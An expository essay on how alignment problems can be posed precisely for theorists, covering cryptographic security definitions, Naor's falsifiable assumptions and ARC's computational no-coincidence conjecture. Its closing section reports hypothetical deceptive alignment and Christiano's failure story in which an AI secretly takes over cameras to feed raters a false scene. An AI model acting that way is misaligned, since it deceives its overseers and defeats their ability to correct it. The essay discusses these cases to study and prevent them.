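# What makes an alignment problem well posed for theorists

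## What does a theorist need from a problem statement?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people checking them. Its results so far come mostly from experiments in which researchers train a model, probe it, change something and publish what worked. Some of these researchers also want help from mathematicians, decision theorists and theoretical computer scientists, who prove theorems about what computers can do with limited time and memory. They want this help because a safety method that works on every model available today may fail on a stronger one, when failure would do far more harm. A theorem covers every system that satisfies its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet.

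The AI company OpenAI recruited Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, in 2022. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he recalls that Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and others argued to him that "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough where safety is the concern. But Aaronson lacked something to prove. In *OpenAI!*, which announced the move, he wrote that a technical question with even a small chance of an answer was most likely to draw him into the field. Three years later he had his own research group and was still looking for good problems. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he wrote up in December 2025, he connects this search with the "central difficulty" of his alignment work. Nearly all progress in the field had been empirical, and he had no systematic answer to what a theorist could do about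 it, only a collection of separate problems where theory had helped or might. He asked alignment researchers to email him more problems.

Alignment has many worries but few well-defined problems, and Aaronson gave a reason in an April 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. He said that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data to make progress, because each provides "something external to yourself that can tell you when you were wrong". He thought alignment had gone for decades with neither, and he advised breaking off small pieces of the subject for which one or the other exists.

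A theorist with no experiment to run has to rely on the problem statement for this, so every word in it needs a definition. When Aaronson announced his move to OpenAI, a reader asked him about the computational complexity of alignment: given one agent, how hard is it to align another agent with it? No proof could have answered the question, because "align" was undefined. Aaronson replied that most of the difficulty lies in building a framework that defines the word.

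### Two meanings of "well posed"

In mathematics, "well posed" has a strict meaning, which Steven Bellenot (2014), in *The well posed student*, traces to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard in 1902. It applies to differential equations together with their data, such as the starting temperature at each point of a metal bar. ETSU's *Well-Posed Problems* (2019), a set of university course notes, gives the usual three conditions: a solution exists, there is only one, and a small change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. Predicting how the bar cools is well posed, but working out its earlier temperatures from the cooled bar is not. Heat flow smooths out differences, so a tiny error in measuring the cooled bar can correspond to a huge difference in its temperatures an hour earlier.

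Theoretical computer scientists usually use "well posed" in a looser sense, which is the one that matters for alignment. A problem is well posed if its statement fixes the objects, the allowed resources and the test of success, so that people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether someone has solved it. Hadamard's conditions do not carry over. "Is there a fast algorithm for this task?" is a good question even if the answer is no, and if the answer is yes, many different algorithms may work. Requiring stability would also be too strict, because a small change in the input can change the answer completely. For example, 91 factors into 7 times 13, while 92 factors into 2 times 2 times 23.

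Even a looser standard can be hard to meet. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar devoted a paper to identifying the random neural networks for which it makes sense to ask one question about explanation, the no-coincidence conjecture. They did not answer the question, and Aaronson describes the result as the prerequisites for "properly asking" it.

### Finding, checking and the choice of inputs

Theorists usually state alignment problems using a few terms from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. One example can introduce nearly all of them. Suppose a neural network reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1, where 1 stands for some harmful action. Does any input make the network output 1?

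The obvious method is to try every input, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the length makes an n² algorithm take four times as many steps, but it squares the number of steps for a 2ⁿ algorithm, so exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical.

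Once someone has found a harmful input, a sceptic can confirm it by running the network once. The harmful input is a *witness*, and the efficient procedure that checks it is a *verifier*. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short witness that a polynomial-time verifier can check, and *coNP* contains those in which every "no" has one. "Does this network have a harmful input?" is in NP, and "Is this network free of harmful inputs?" is in coNP, because a single harmful input proves that the answer is "no". A safety researcher wants a "yes" to the second question, but nobody knows what short evidence for that "yes" would look like in general.

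Aaronson notes that the first question is also *NP-hard*, meaning that an efficient algorithm that answered it for every network would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time). If they are right, finding a solution can be far harder than recognising one, which is part of the attraction for people who hope that weak overseers could check the work of strong AI systems. But Aaronson cautions that this gap tends to be modest in machine learning. For example, recognising pictures of cats is easier than generating them, but by much less than the theory of NP would allow.

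NP-hardness is a statement about the *worst case*. It means that no efficient algorithm succeeds on all networks (if P ≠ NP), but one could still succeed on the networks that people actually train. An *average-case* statement concerns most instances (inputs to the problem, here networks) drawn from some distribution. A claim that a problem is hard on average must specify the distribution, because the difficulty can depend on it. For example, finding a factor of a random whole number is easy at least half the time, because half of whole numbers are even. Cryptographers who rely on the difficulty of factoring therefore specify that they multiply two random primes of equal length.

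### One game, part by part

A complete statement of a problem about security or safety has to settle at least these things:

- the objects that a solution consists of, and what they must do;
- the instances, including who or what chooses them;
- the adversary model, that is, what an imagined opponent knows, may choose and may ask for;
- the limits on computation, for both sides;
- the order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists";
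- the success criterion.

Encryption illustrates all of them, because cryptographers turned a vague concern (nobody should learn anything from an intercepted message) into a problem that strangers could solve. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt. The early schemes relied on functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert without the secret. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, objected that "hard to invert" was the wrong test, because a function can be hard to invert and still reveal part of its input. A standard example is exponentiation modulo a prime, where recovering the whole exponent seems infeasible but anyone can compute its last bit. Even one leaked bit can matter, since in a card game played over the telephone it could reveal a card's suit.

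They replaced the test with a game. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) gives the version that follows. The adversary is an algorithm that runs in two stages.

1. The key generator takes a number k, the security parameter, which sets the size of the keys, and produces a public key and a secret key.
2. The adversary's first stage reads the public key and outputs two messages of equal length, x₀ and x₁, plus any notes it wants to keep.
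3. A fair coin b picks one of the two messages, and the scheme encrypts it. The result, y, is the challenge.
4. The adversary's second stage reads y and the notes and guesses b.

The adversary's score, called its *advantage*, is 2·Pr[correct guess] − 1. Blind guessing scores 0 and always guessing correctly scores 1. The scheme is secure if every polynomial-time adversary has a *negligible* advantage, one that eventually drops below 1/k, 1/k², and every other fixed power of 1/k as k grows.

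The objects here are three polynomial-time algorithms, which generate keys, encrypt and decrypt. Bellare and colleagues also require that decryption always recover the message. Without this requirement, the problem would have a trivial solution, meaning one that satisfies the statement as written but misses its purpose. A scheme could encrypt every message as a zero, which would leak nothing but make the message impossible to recover. The equal-length rule similarly prevents the adversary from winning trivially. Encryption does not hide length, so an adversary that could submit one short message and one long one would always win without exposing a meaningful flaw.

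Each instance combines a random key with a message chosen by the adversary, so the guarantee is average-case over keys and close to worst-case over messages. Goldwasser and Micali had a specific failure in mind when they insisted on covering every message distribution. Michael Rabin had proposed encrypting a message m as m² modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes, and had proved that anyone able to undo this for even a small share of numbers could factor n. The proof gives the decoder the square of a random number i. The decoder returns a square root, which half the time differs from both i and −i, and such a root yields a factor of n. This argument depends on i being random, but English sentences, written as numbers, make up a vanishing fraction of all numbers. Rabin's theorem, though correct, therefore does not rule out a decoder that works only on squares of sentences. Given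 the square of a sentence, this decoder returns the sentence, which the tester already had, and given the square of a random number, it returns nothing useful. It could decrypt everyone's English messages without helping anyone factor n.

The order of the quantifiers also matters. The definition requires that for every efficient adversary and every power c, there is a key size beyond which the advantage stays below 1/kᶜ. Moving "there is a key size" to the front would turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one, because a single size would have to work against all adversaries at once. For any fixed size, some program tries every possible key of that size and guesses blindly at all other sizes. The search could be impractically long, but its running time is constant for that fixed size, so the program still counts as polynomial-time.

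The success criterion covers more than it seems to. It requires only that an eavesdropper be unable to tell apart the encryptions of two messages of their own choosing, which is an odd thing for a spy to want. But Goldwasser and Micali proved that every scheme that meets this narrow criterion also has semantic security, a property they defined that is much closer to the original concern. Semantic security means that whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about a message from its encryption, they could have computed without it. Other researchers later proposed further definitions, several of which also turned out to be equivalent, and Bellare and colleagues cite this work as justification for adopting the game. This is about as strong as evidence gets for a formalization's faithfulness, the degree to which solving the formal problem would relieve the concern behind it.

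The criterion also ruled out RSA, the best-known public-key scheme of the time, even though nobody knew how to invert it. RSA always encrypted the same message in the same way. Any scheme that does this loses the game, because the adversary can encrypt both candidates with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme flips coins during encryption, so every message has many possible encryptions.

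The remaining part is the adversary. Goldwasser and Micali's was a passive eavesdropper that could only compute from the public key and the encrypted message. By 1998 cryptographers had two stronger ones. In the "lunchtime" attack, the adversary may submit ciphertexts (encrypted messages) of its choice and receive their decryptions, but only until the challenge appears. In the adaptive attack, it may also submit ciphertexts afterwards, except the challenge itself, which must be excluded because the adversary could otherwise ask for its decryption.

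A few extra questions can break a scheme that withstands the lunchtime attack. Suppose we start with such a scheme and build a new one that encrypts each message twice, once as it stands and once with every bit flipped, and sends the two results side by side. Decryption reads the first half and ignores the second. Bellare and colleagues proved that the new scheme still withstands the lunchtime attack, but an adaptive adversary can break it with one question. The adversary swaps the two halves of the challenge, asks for the decryption, which is permitted because the swapped ciphertext is different from the challenge, and receives the message with its bits flipped. So "design a secure encryption scheme" is at least two different problems, and a solution to one can fail completely at the other.

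The choice also mattered in practice. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that a popular RSA-based standard was insecure even against the lunchtime attack, and he described a commonly used protocol for which this caused problems. Bellare and colleagues concede that the adaptive attack sounds artificial if taken literally, since it assumes an attacker who can decrypt everything except the one message they care about. But they argue that something very like it arises when two computers agree on a shared key, and that the strong definition makes schemes harder to misuse as parts of larger systems. Apparently they needed the model to provide guarantees that other people could build on, not a realistic account of the adversary.

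### Assumptions that someone could refute

Security proofs of this kind are conditional. Nobody can prove that factoring is hard, so cryptographers assume it and prove that a scheme is secure if the assumption holds. The cryptographer Moni Naor pointed out in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) that this can become circular. In his example, Alice tells Bob that her new signature scheme is secure, assuming that nobody who has seen many signatures can produce a new one. Bob wonders whether she has assumed anything less than the security of the scheme itself.

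Naor proposed ranking assumptions by how hard it would be to show that they are false. Anyone who relies on an assumption should be able to publish a challenge, which is a small random puzzle. If the assumption is false, somebody can solve the puzzle with high probability, in a time related to the time it takes to break the assumption. An efficient verifier then checks the solution, ideally using only public information. This formalizes Aaronson's external check, since the verifier can confirm a solution without making any judgment about cryptography.

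Naor states the hardness of factoring as the assumption that no algorithm running in time t factors a random product of two n-bit primes with probability above ε. A challenge to factor one such product may not expose a false assumption. If ε is one in a million and two in every million products are easy to factor, the assumption is false, but a randomly chosen product will almost certainly be a hard one, so nobody can refute the assumption. Naor instead proposes publishing a random hash function (a rule that maps long numbers to shorter ones) and a target value, and accepting any two primes whose product hashes to the target. So many products hash to the target that some will be easy to factor, and a person who can factor only the easy ones can search for them.

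Factoring therefore belongs to Naor's best class, the efficiently falsifiable assumptions. The next class down contains assumptions whose challenges grow much longer as ε shrinks. The third contains the "somewhat falsifiable" assumptions, for which the referee may have to run the supposed attacker's program to see whether it wins. "This encryption scheme is secure" generally belongs to the third class, because the adversary in the stronger games needs answers to questions it chooses during the attack, which a challenge published in advance can't provide.

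Some assumptions fall outside all three classes, again because of the order of the quantifiers. In one example, a program is given numbers g and h, and the only conceivable way to produce a certain kind of matching pair is to pick a secret exponent z and raise both numbers to it. The assumption is that for every efficient program that outputs such pairs, there exists another that outputs the same pairs along with z. Finding a program that produces pairs in a way nobody understands would not refute this, because the companion program might exist without anyone having found it.

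Naor acknowledges that the ranking has limits. It ignores history, so an assumption that has survived decades of attack can be in the same class as one written down last week. A statement outside the classes can still be true and useful, but a doubter has no single counterexample to give the referee. At least one prominent question in alignment has this problem. The conjecture that Aaronson and Dunbar were preparing to ask has the form "for every network with a certain unlikely property, there exists a short witness to it", and one network with no known witness would not disprove it.

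## How was an informal belief about explanation turned into a formal conjecture?

The no-coincidence conjecture grew out of the observation that mathematicians often feel certain of statements that nobody has proved. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers tried to explain where this certainty comes from. One of his examples is the belief that π is a normal number, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. The digit 7 should make up a tenth of the digits, the pair 37 a hundredth of the pairs, and so on. Nobody is close to a proof, and nobody has even ruled out that every digit of π beyond some point is a 0 or a 1.

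In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) argues in two steps that π is normal. If the digits had a bias, there would be a reason for it, and almost every reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits, and no pattern has appeared. The first step is an instance of what he calls the *no-coincidence principle*, the principle that when an "apparently outrageous coincidence" occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, e^(π√163) lies within a trillionth of a whole number because it equals a sum whose first two terms are 640,320³ and 744 and whose other terms are tiny.

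A reason in this sense need not be a proof. For example, among the primes up to a given limit, those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians had a convincing informal explanation for this bias when their only proofs still assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in February 2025, Eric Neyman describes an attempt to make the principle exact. ARC, a small nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, looks for explanations of how trained neural networks produce their behaviour, which makes sense only if such explanations exist. Its staff found that some researchers shared Gowers's intuition and others did not, and that the claim was so vague that it was hard to argue about. In 2023 they formulated a precise version. Aaronson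 credits the question to Paul Christiano, who was then at ARC.

ARC's researchers had to define both "outrageous coincidence" and "reason". Gowers has to restrict his principle to sufficiently natural statements, because anyone who tries millions of arbitrary formulas will eventually find one that comes within a millionth of a whole number by luck. But whether a statement is natural is a matter of mathematical taste, which a problem statement should not depend on. The researchers replaced taste with a count, treating a coincidence as outrageous if it is so improbable that luck should not produce even one example among all the objects somebody could have picked.

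### A first attempt with triangles

The work began with random graphs made of three groups of n points. Each possible line between points in different groups is present with probability p, where p is about 1/√n. A triangle is three points, one from each group, with all three lines present. If n is 10,000 and p is 1/100, about 3 million of the 300 million possible lines appear, and they form about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand.

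ARC set the threshold for an outrageous coincidence slightly above n^1.75 triangles, which is more than ten million when n is 10,000. If triangle counts followed a bell curve, an excess this large would be so unlikely that, for large n, we would not expect to find it in any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs.

The "reason" became an advice string, which a verifier receives as evidence along with the graph. Every graph with that many triangles must have some advice string that makes the verifier accept, while a random graph must, with high probability, have none. ARC also had to limit the verifier to a running time proportional to the number of lines, because a verifier allowed any polynomial running time could count the triangles without the advice.

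A verifier of this kind does exist, which is a bit disappointing. One way to build it is to write the lines between two of the groups as an n-by-n table of 0s and 1s and subtract p from every entry. The number of triangles depends on the product of three such tables. Standard matrix inequalities show that this number can be far above n^1.75 only if the graph has far too many lines, or if one of the adjusted tables stretches some list of n numbers much more than a random table would. The advice can therefore be that list, and the verifier can check the stretching by multiplying the table by the list once.

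Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result from triangles to longer polygons and to permanents (a matrix's permanent resembles its determinant but appears to be far harder to compute). ARC concluded that none of these settings was rich enough to produce an interesting principle. In the triangle case, for example, a single kind of reason accounts for every possible coincidence. To capture the belief that *all* surprising structure has an explanation, a conjecture needs a setting where structure can take many forms.

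### Three kinds of circuit

ARC turned to Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates that convert input bits into output bits. They are about as varied as computation in general, and many mathematical statements can be rewritten as statements about circuits, including Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

The first draft of the conjecture used circuits that read n bits and output one bit. The coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier had to accept every such circuit when given suitable advice, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice could make it accept.

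This draft had two faults. The first was that random circuits do not behave like random functions. An ordinary gate such as AND merges two bits into one, so differences between inputs tend to get lost. Under some of the most natural ways of drawing a deep circuit at random, most circuits give the same output for every input, so it is no coincidence when one always outputs 1. The second fault was that the draft allowed a trivial solution, which a better way of drawing circuits would not have ruled out. A verifier could ignore the advice, run the circuit on seven fixed inputs and accept if it saw seven 1s. It would accept every circuit that always outputs 1, and it would accept a random function with probability 1/128, which is below the permitted 1%. Yet nothing in this procedure explains why a circuit behaves as it does.

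To block it, ARC changed the property. In the second draft, a circuit read 2n bits and output n bits, and the coincidence was that it never output all zeros. A random function gives all zeros on any particular input with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so about 2ⁿ of them should give all zeros, and it would be remarkable if none did. But a verifier can no longer learn much from samples. With n = 100, it would have to try around 10³⁰ inputs to expect one all-zero output. Almost every random circuit would therefore pass a short test, and the verifier would accept far more than 1% of them.

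But the circuits were still ordinary random circuits. If most of them ignore their input, their output bits are fixed at 0 or 1, and such a circuit never outputs all zeros unless every bit is fixed at 0. Avoiding all zeros would then be the normal case, not the coincidence ARC wanted to treat it as.

So the last change was to use *reversible* circuits, in which each gate's outputs determine its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1, and applying it again restores the original bits. A reversible circuit loses no information, so it cannot compute a constant function. Theorists conjecture that random reversible circuits of moderate depth are pseudorandom permutations, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish them from a random reshuffling of all possible strings.

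### The conjecture

Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C that has property P, there is an advice string π, with length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1 (that is, V accepts);
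- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

ARC suggests a specific distribution for the random circuits. Each circuit has n² layers of n gates, and the 3n wires connect to the gates of each layer at random. Each gate is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. ARC expects that the details don't matter much as long as the circuit is deep enough to mix its input well. Some distributions would make the problem trivial, though. If every gate were a Toffoli gate, an input of all zeros would always come out as all zeros, because a Toffoli gate flips a bit only when the other two are 1. No circuit would then have property P, and a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy both conditions.

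How unlikely is P? Treat C as a random permutation of the strings of 3n bits. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n bits left to choose, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. Each one lands on an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and these events are nearly independent. The probability that none of them does is therefore about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) = [(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ)]^(2ⁿ) ≈ (1/e)^(2ⁿ) = e^(−2ⁿ),

because (1 − 1/N)^N approaches 1/e as N grows.

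With n = 4, the circuit works on 12 bits, and 2⁸ = 256 inputs end in four zeros. Each has a 1 in 16 chance of producing an output that also ends in four zeros, so we would expect about 16 such outputs. The probability of getting none is (15/16)²⁵⁶, or about 7 in 100 million. (The approximation e⁻¹⁶ gives 11 in 100 million.) At n = 10, the probability is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

ARC's replacement for naturalness matters here because a small probability alone doesn't rule out lucky examples when there are a great many circuits. At n = 4 there are vastly more than 100 million circuits, so luck should produce plenty of examples. But as n increases, the number of circuits grows much more slowly than the probability shrinks. At n = 20, writing down one of ARC's circuits takes at most about 231,000 bits, so there are at most 2^231,000 circuits, while the probability e^(−2²⁰) is roughly 2^(−1,500,000). If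 circuits had property P only by luck, we should expect no circuit of that size to have it.

Some circuits do have this property, however. The simplest consists of 3n NOT gates side by side, which flip every bit, so an input that ends in zeros produces an output that ends in ones. The estimate fails here because the circuit is not a random permutation, which is easy to see from its gates. ARC believes that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, and that a short advice string can identify that structure.

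ARC's researchers have some experimental evidence. In each small reversible circuit with property P that they examined, the structure responsible was very obvious. I would not read much into this alone, since structure is easiest to spot in small circuits.

### Why 99% and not 100%

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is a problem in coNP, like deciding whether a network is free of harmful inputs. The conjecture adds a kind of evidence for "yes" answers. If this evidence were always reliable, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false.

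The connection runs through a reduction from *Circuit-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether an ordinary circuit C, with n input bits and one output bit, outputs 1 on any input. If it does, C is satisfiable. Given such a C, build a new circuit C′ on 3n bits, divided into three blocks x, y and z of n bits each:

- if C(x) = 1, C′ changes nothing and outputs (x, y, z);
- if C(x) = 0, C′ flips every bit of z and leaves x and y alone.

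C′ is reversible because it leaves x unchanged, so a second run undoes the first. Suppose an input ends in n zeros, so z is all zeros. If C(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros, and C′ does not have property P. If C(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. So C′ has property P exactly when C outputs 0 on every x, that is, when C is *unsatisfiable*.

A footnote in the Alignment Research Center's post mistakenly states that P holds exactly when C is satisfiable, rather than unsatisfiable. This error doesn't affect the argument, because the corrected reduction proves the main text's claim that deciding P is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP.

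Suppose that V never accepted a circuit that lacks P. Anyone could then certify that C is unsatisfiable by building C′ and supplying the advice that makes V accept it. Every problem in coNP would have short, checkable evidence for its "yes" answers, so NP would equal coNP.

The 99% threshold allows V to make mistakes, as long as it makes few on random circuits. This makes V's task much easier, because it only has to recognise, with the help of the advice, that a circuit is unusual in a way that might give it property P, rather than establish that the circuit has P. For instance, V could accept every circuit with a strange mix of gate types without checking what the gates do.

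ARC gives an example of mistakes that V can hardly avoid, using a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. Only the scrambled part matters. It has 2ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ), or about 1/e, so roughly 37% of such circuits have property P and 63% do not, with no visible difference between the two groups. V has to accept the 37%, but the only evidence available is that the first n bits are unchanged, which is also true of the 63%. Under the 99% rule, V can accept both groups, because random circuits almost never leave n bits unchanged. A 100% rule would require V to distinguish between them.

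### Could the 99% be raised?

The 99% figure is arbitrary. ARC's researchers chose it to get a bold statement without working out how the error rate should depend on everything else. They suspect the conjecture would still hold if 99% were replaced by 1 − ε for any small ε, as long as the verifier could take longer as ε shrank.

De Bona, who was not involved in formulating the conjecture, tried to derive something like this in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). The argument starts from a slightly weaker form of the conjecture, in which the 99% refers only to random circuits that lack P. It then uses the verifier against its own mistakes:

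1. Call a circuit a false alarm if it lacks P but V accepts it with some advice. At most 1% of the random circuits that lack P are false alarms.
2. A false alarm has a short witness, consisting of an input that shows P fails and the advice that fooled V. The set of false alarms is therefore in NP.
3. Deciding that a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, so there is an efficient translation f that takes false alarms to circuits that lack P and takes all other circuits to circuits that have it.
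4. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice.

A circuit that really has P still passes, because it is not a false alarm, so f(C) also has P and V accepts f(C) given the right advice. A false alarm passes only if V also wrongly accepts f(C). If V correctly rejects f(C) for at least a fraction δ of the false alarms, the error rate falls from 1% to at most (1 − δ)%, and the procedure can start again with the new verifier. With δ = 0.1, 88 rounds would bring the error rate below one in a million.

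If each translation squares the length of the circuit, 88 rounds raise that length to the power 2⁸⁸. This still counts as polynomial time because the exponent is fixed, but no one could ever run such a verifier.

The argument also assumes that a suitable δ exists, which De Bona calls *Reduction-Regularity*. This assumption could fail because false alarms are structured circuits by definition, and the translation might preserve enough of that structure to make V err every time. De Bona thinks the assumption is reasonable, since one could translate first into a different problem, such as the satisfiability of logical formulas, and then back into circuits, which would probably remove the structure.

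ARC's researchers replied that they did not see why the assumption should hold. They also found the amplified statement plausible, so they would not have lost much confidence in the original even if De Bona had proved the implication outright. They were more sceptical about an earlier version, in which a stronger assumption gave a verifier that needed much less computation, growing only with the logarithm of 1/ε. There are only exponentially many circuits of any given size, so one could set ε low enough to rule out even a single mistake while keeping log(1/ε) polynomial in the size. The verifier would then be perfect, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP after all. ARC's researchers doubted that anyone could show this so easily. De Bona agreed that this version needed a further optimistic assumption, that the translations do not require more computation from round to round.

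The exchange shows that ARC can believe both its conjecture and that NP ≠ coNP only because it is hard to get from "almost all" to "all".

### What ARC wanted from an answer

A trained neural network's surprising property is that it predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights does. ARC wants to find the structure inside the network that explains this. Unlike most researchers who study the insides of networks, ARC does not require the explanation to be understandable to people, because it thinks it unsafe to assume that the structures relevant to safety will be. Instead, an algorithm would use the explanation. It might detect when a model produces a familiar-looking output for an unfamiliar reason, or estimate the probability of a catastrophic output too rare to show up in testing.

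This plan requires the explanation to cover all of the network's performance, and it is reasonable to doubt that complete explanations exist. ARC answers this doubt with the no-coincidence principle, and its researchers say their agenda rests partly on it. If the conjecture turned out to be false, they might stop believing that networks are explainable in their sense and look for a different line of research.

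Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) draw similar lessons in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They think a proof of the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make it feasible to interpret AI models from the inside. A refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect some inside our models.

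The second inference seems too strong to me. The conjecture covers *every* circuit with property P, so a few inexplicable circuits of each size would defeat a verifier, even if no training process ever produced anything like them. The first inference also has a gap. If the conjecture is true, each circuit has a short explanation, but there may be no efficient way to find it, and ARC's plan requires finding it.

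The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that the statement may be imperfect. It could be true for what Neyman calls "unsatisfying reasons". Some clever sampling method might satisfy both conditions, as the seven-input test did for the first draft, or V might rely on advice that can't naturally be read as a description of the circuit's structure. The statement could also be false for reasons unrelated to explanations. ARC considers it more likely that the statement is true for unsatisfying reasons, and says it would revise the statement if someone trivialized it. As a firmer safeguard, one reader proposed showing that the conjecture implies the result ARC wants about real models.

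### Doubts, and the prospects for settling it

Aaronson doubts that the conjecture is true. He suspects that when a network or circuit does have the unlikely property, it might by default have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". He likes the question anyway, because it has an answer that would be informative either way. According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists also think the conjecture is false.

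Other doubters cite Gödel's result that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and argue that it would be odd if none of these statements looked like a coincidence. ARC replies that the advice doesn't have to be a proof. It only has to separate circuits that might have property P from random ones. Another objection is that most simple computations behave as they do for no reason shorter than the computation itself. ARC can accept much of this too, since arbitrary facts are usually not surprising. For example, a program that halts after exactly 100 steps needs no explanation, because plenty of programs halt after about that long. The conjecture only covers events so improbable that they should never happen by luck.

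Deliberately obfuscating a circuit is unlikely to produce a counterexample. If someone scrambles a circuit with property P until nobody else can see how it works, the advice could contain the original circuit, the reason it has P and a record of the scrambling. V could then replay the scrambling and check that it produces the same circuit. An infinite family of circuits presented with a proof that they all have property P is also unlikely to work, because the proof can serve as the advice. A counterexample would have to be a circuit that has P without anyone, including its maker, being able to explain why. A refutation could still be indirect, showing that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying any of them.

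Refuting the conjecture would also be a historic result, because it would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. If NP equalled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true (given that property P is as rare among random circuits as everyone expects). ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics and so can't be proved from them, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

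As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or disproved the conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about a version they proposed for random neural networks. ARC's researchers had stopped working on the conjecture directly by the time they published it. The group still pursues the larger aim, and its returning executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* about building techniques to find mechanistic explanations of network behaviour. Some of its theoretical work has moved to a different conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", which compares explanations with random sampling and is described in the talk *Low probability estimation*.

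A more modest way to make progress is to propose a specific verifier. ARC thinks it is realistic to find one that probably works, even if nobody could ever prove that it does. Half of such a proposal would be easy to attack. A critic could draw random circuits and look for advice that makes the verifier accept them. Finding it for clearly more than 1% of the circuits would refute the proposal. This is close to the kind of public challenge that Naor wanted for cryptographic assumptions. The other half, that every circuit with property P has suitable advice, can't be tested this way, because failing to find advice doesn't prove that none exists.

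## What should the adversary be allowed to do?

The no-coincidence conjecture has an implicit adversary. The verifier must accept *every* circuit with property P, including whichever one an opponent would pick to defeat it, though nobody thinks such an opponent exists. In cryptography, the adversary represents a spy who wants to read a message. Alignment researchers sometimes mean something similar, because an AI system might work against its overseers. A *deceptively aligned* system, for example, would behave well during training so that it could misbehave later. But often the adversary only represents ignorance about what a neural network will learn. Nobody can predict this in detail, and a method that works whatever the network learns doesn't require the prediction.

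These two uses call for different limits. A real opponent has a definite amount of knowledge and computing power, which people can try to estimate. When the adversary represents ignorance, there is no computing power to estimate, so it is much less clear what the adversary should be able to do.

### Planning for the worst outcome of training

Paul Christiano wants to rule out *egregious misalignment*, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most ways of preventing it depend on facts about neural networks, such as how they generalise and how they change as they get larger. In *My research methodology* (2021), he instead looks for a training algorithm that prevents it whatever those facts turn out to be, and that is cheap enough to compete with ordinary training. He proposes an algorithm, tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned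 AI, and changes or replaces the algorithm if he finds one.

One of Christiano's candidate algorithms trains a model to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for plans that would get high ones. In his failure story, the predictive model understands the world better than the raters do. The search finds a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and makes them show a pleasant but false scene, which the raters prefer to any real outcome. Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, but he rejects the algorithm because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world.

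Requiring stories to be plausible excludes some of them. In one, an AI predicted the world by simulating it atom by atom, including the computer running the simulation, which is impossible. But a milder story, in which the AI's concepts were merely unfamiliar to people, led to the same failure.

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible because any algorithm would surely fail under some conditions. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He argued that theoretical problems surprisingly often have either a solution or a clear explanation of why none exists. If every algorithm failed, he hoped to find a simple case that showed why, or an extra assumption about the world that would rule out the failure.

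A more awkward difficulty is that nobody has defined what makes a story "plausible". A theorist's worst case might be a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, and the theorist can list every point and line in it. Nobody can describe a story about the world that completely. Christiano expected this difference to make it much harder to interest traditional theorists. He pointed out that modern cryptography also began with stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security. The precedent is encouraging, but until alignment researchers reach a similar definition, people who disagree about AI can also disagree about which stories are plausible.

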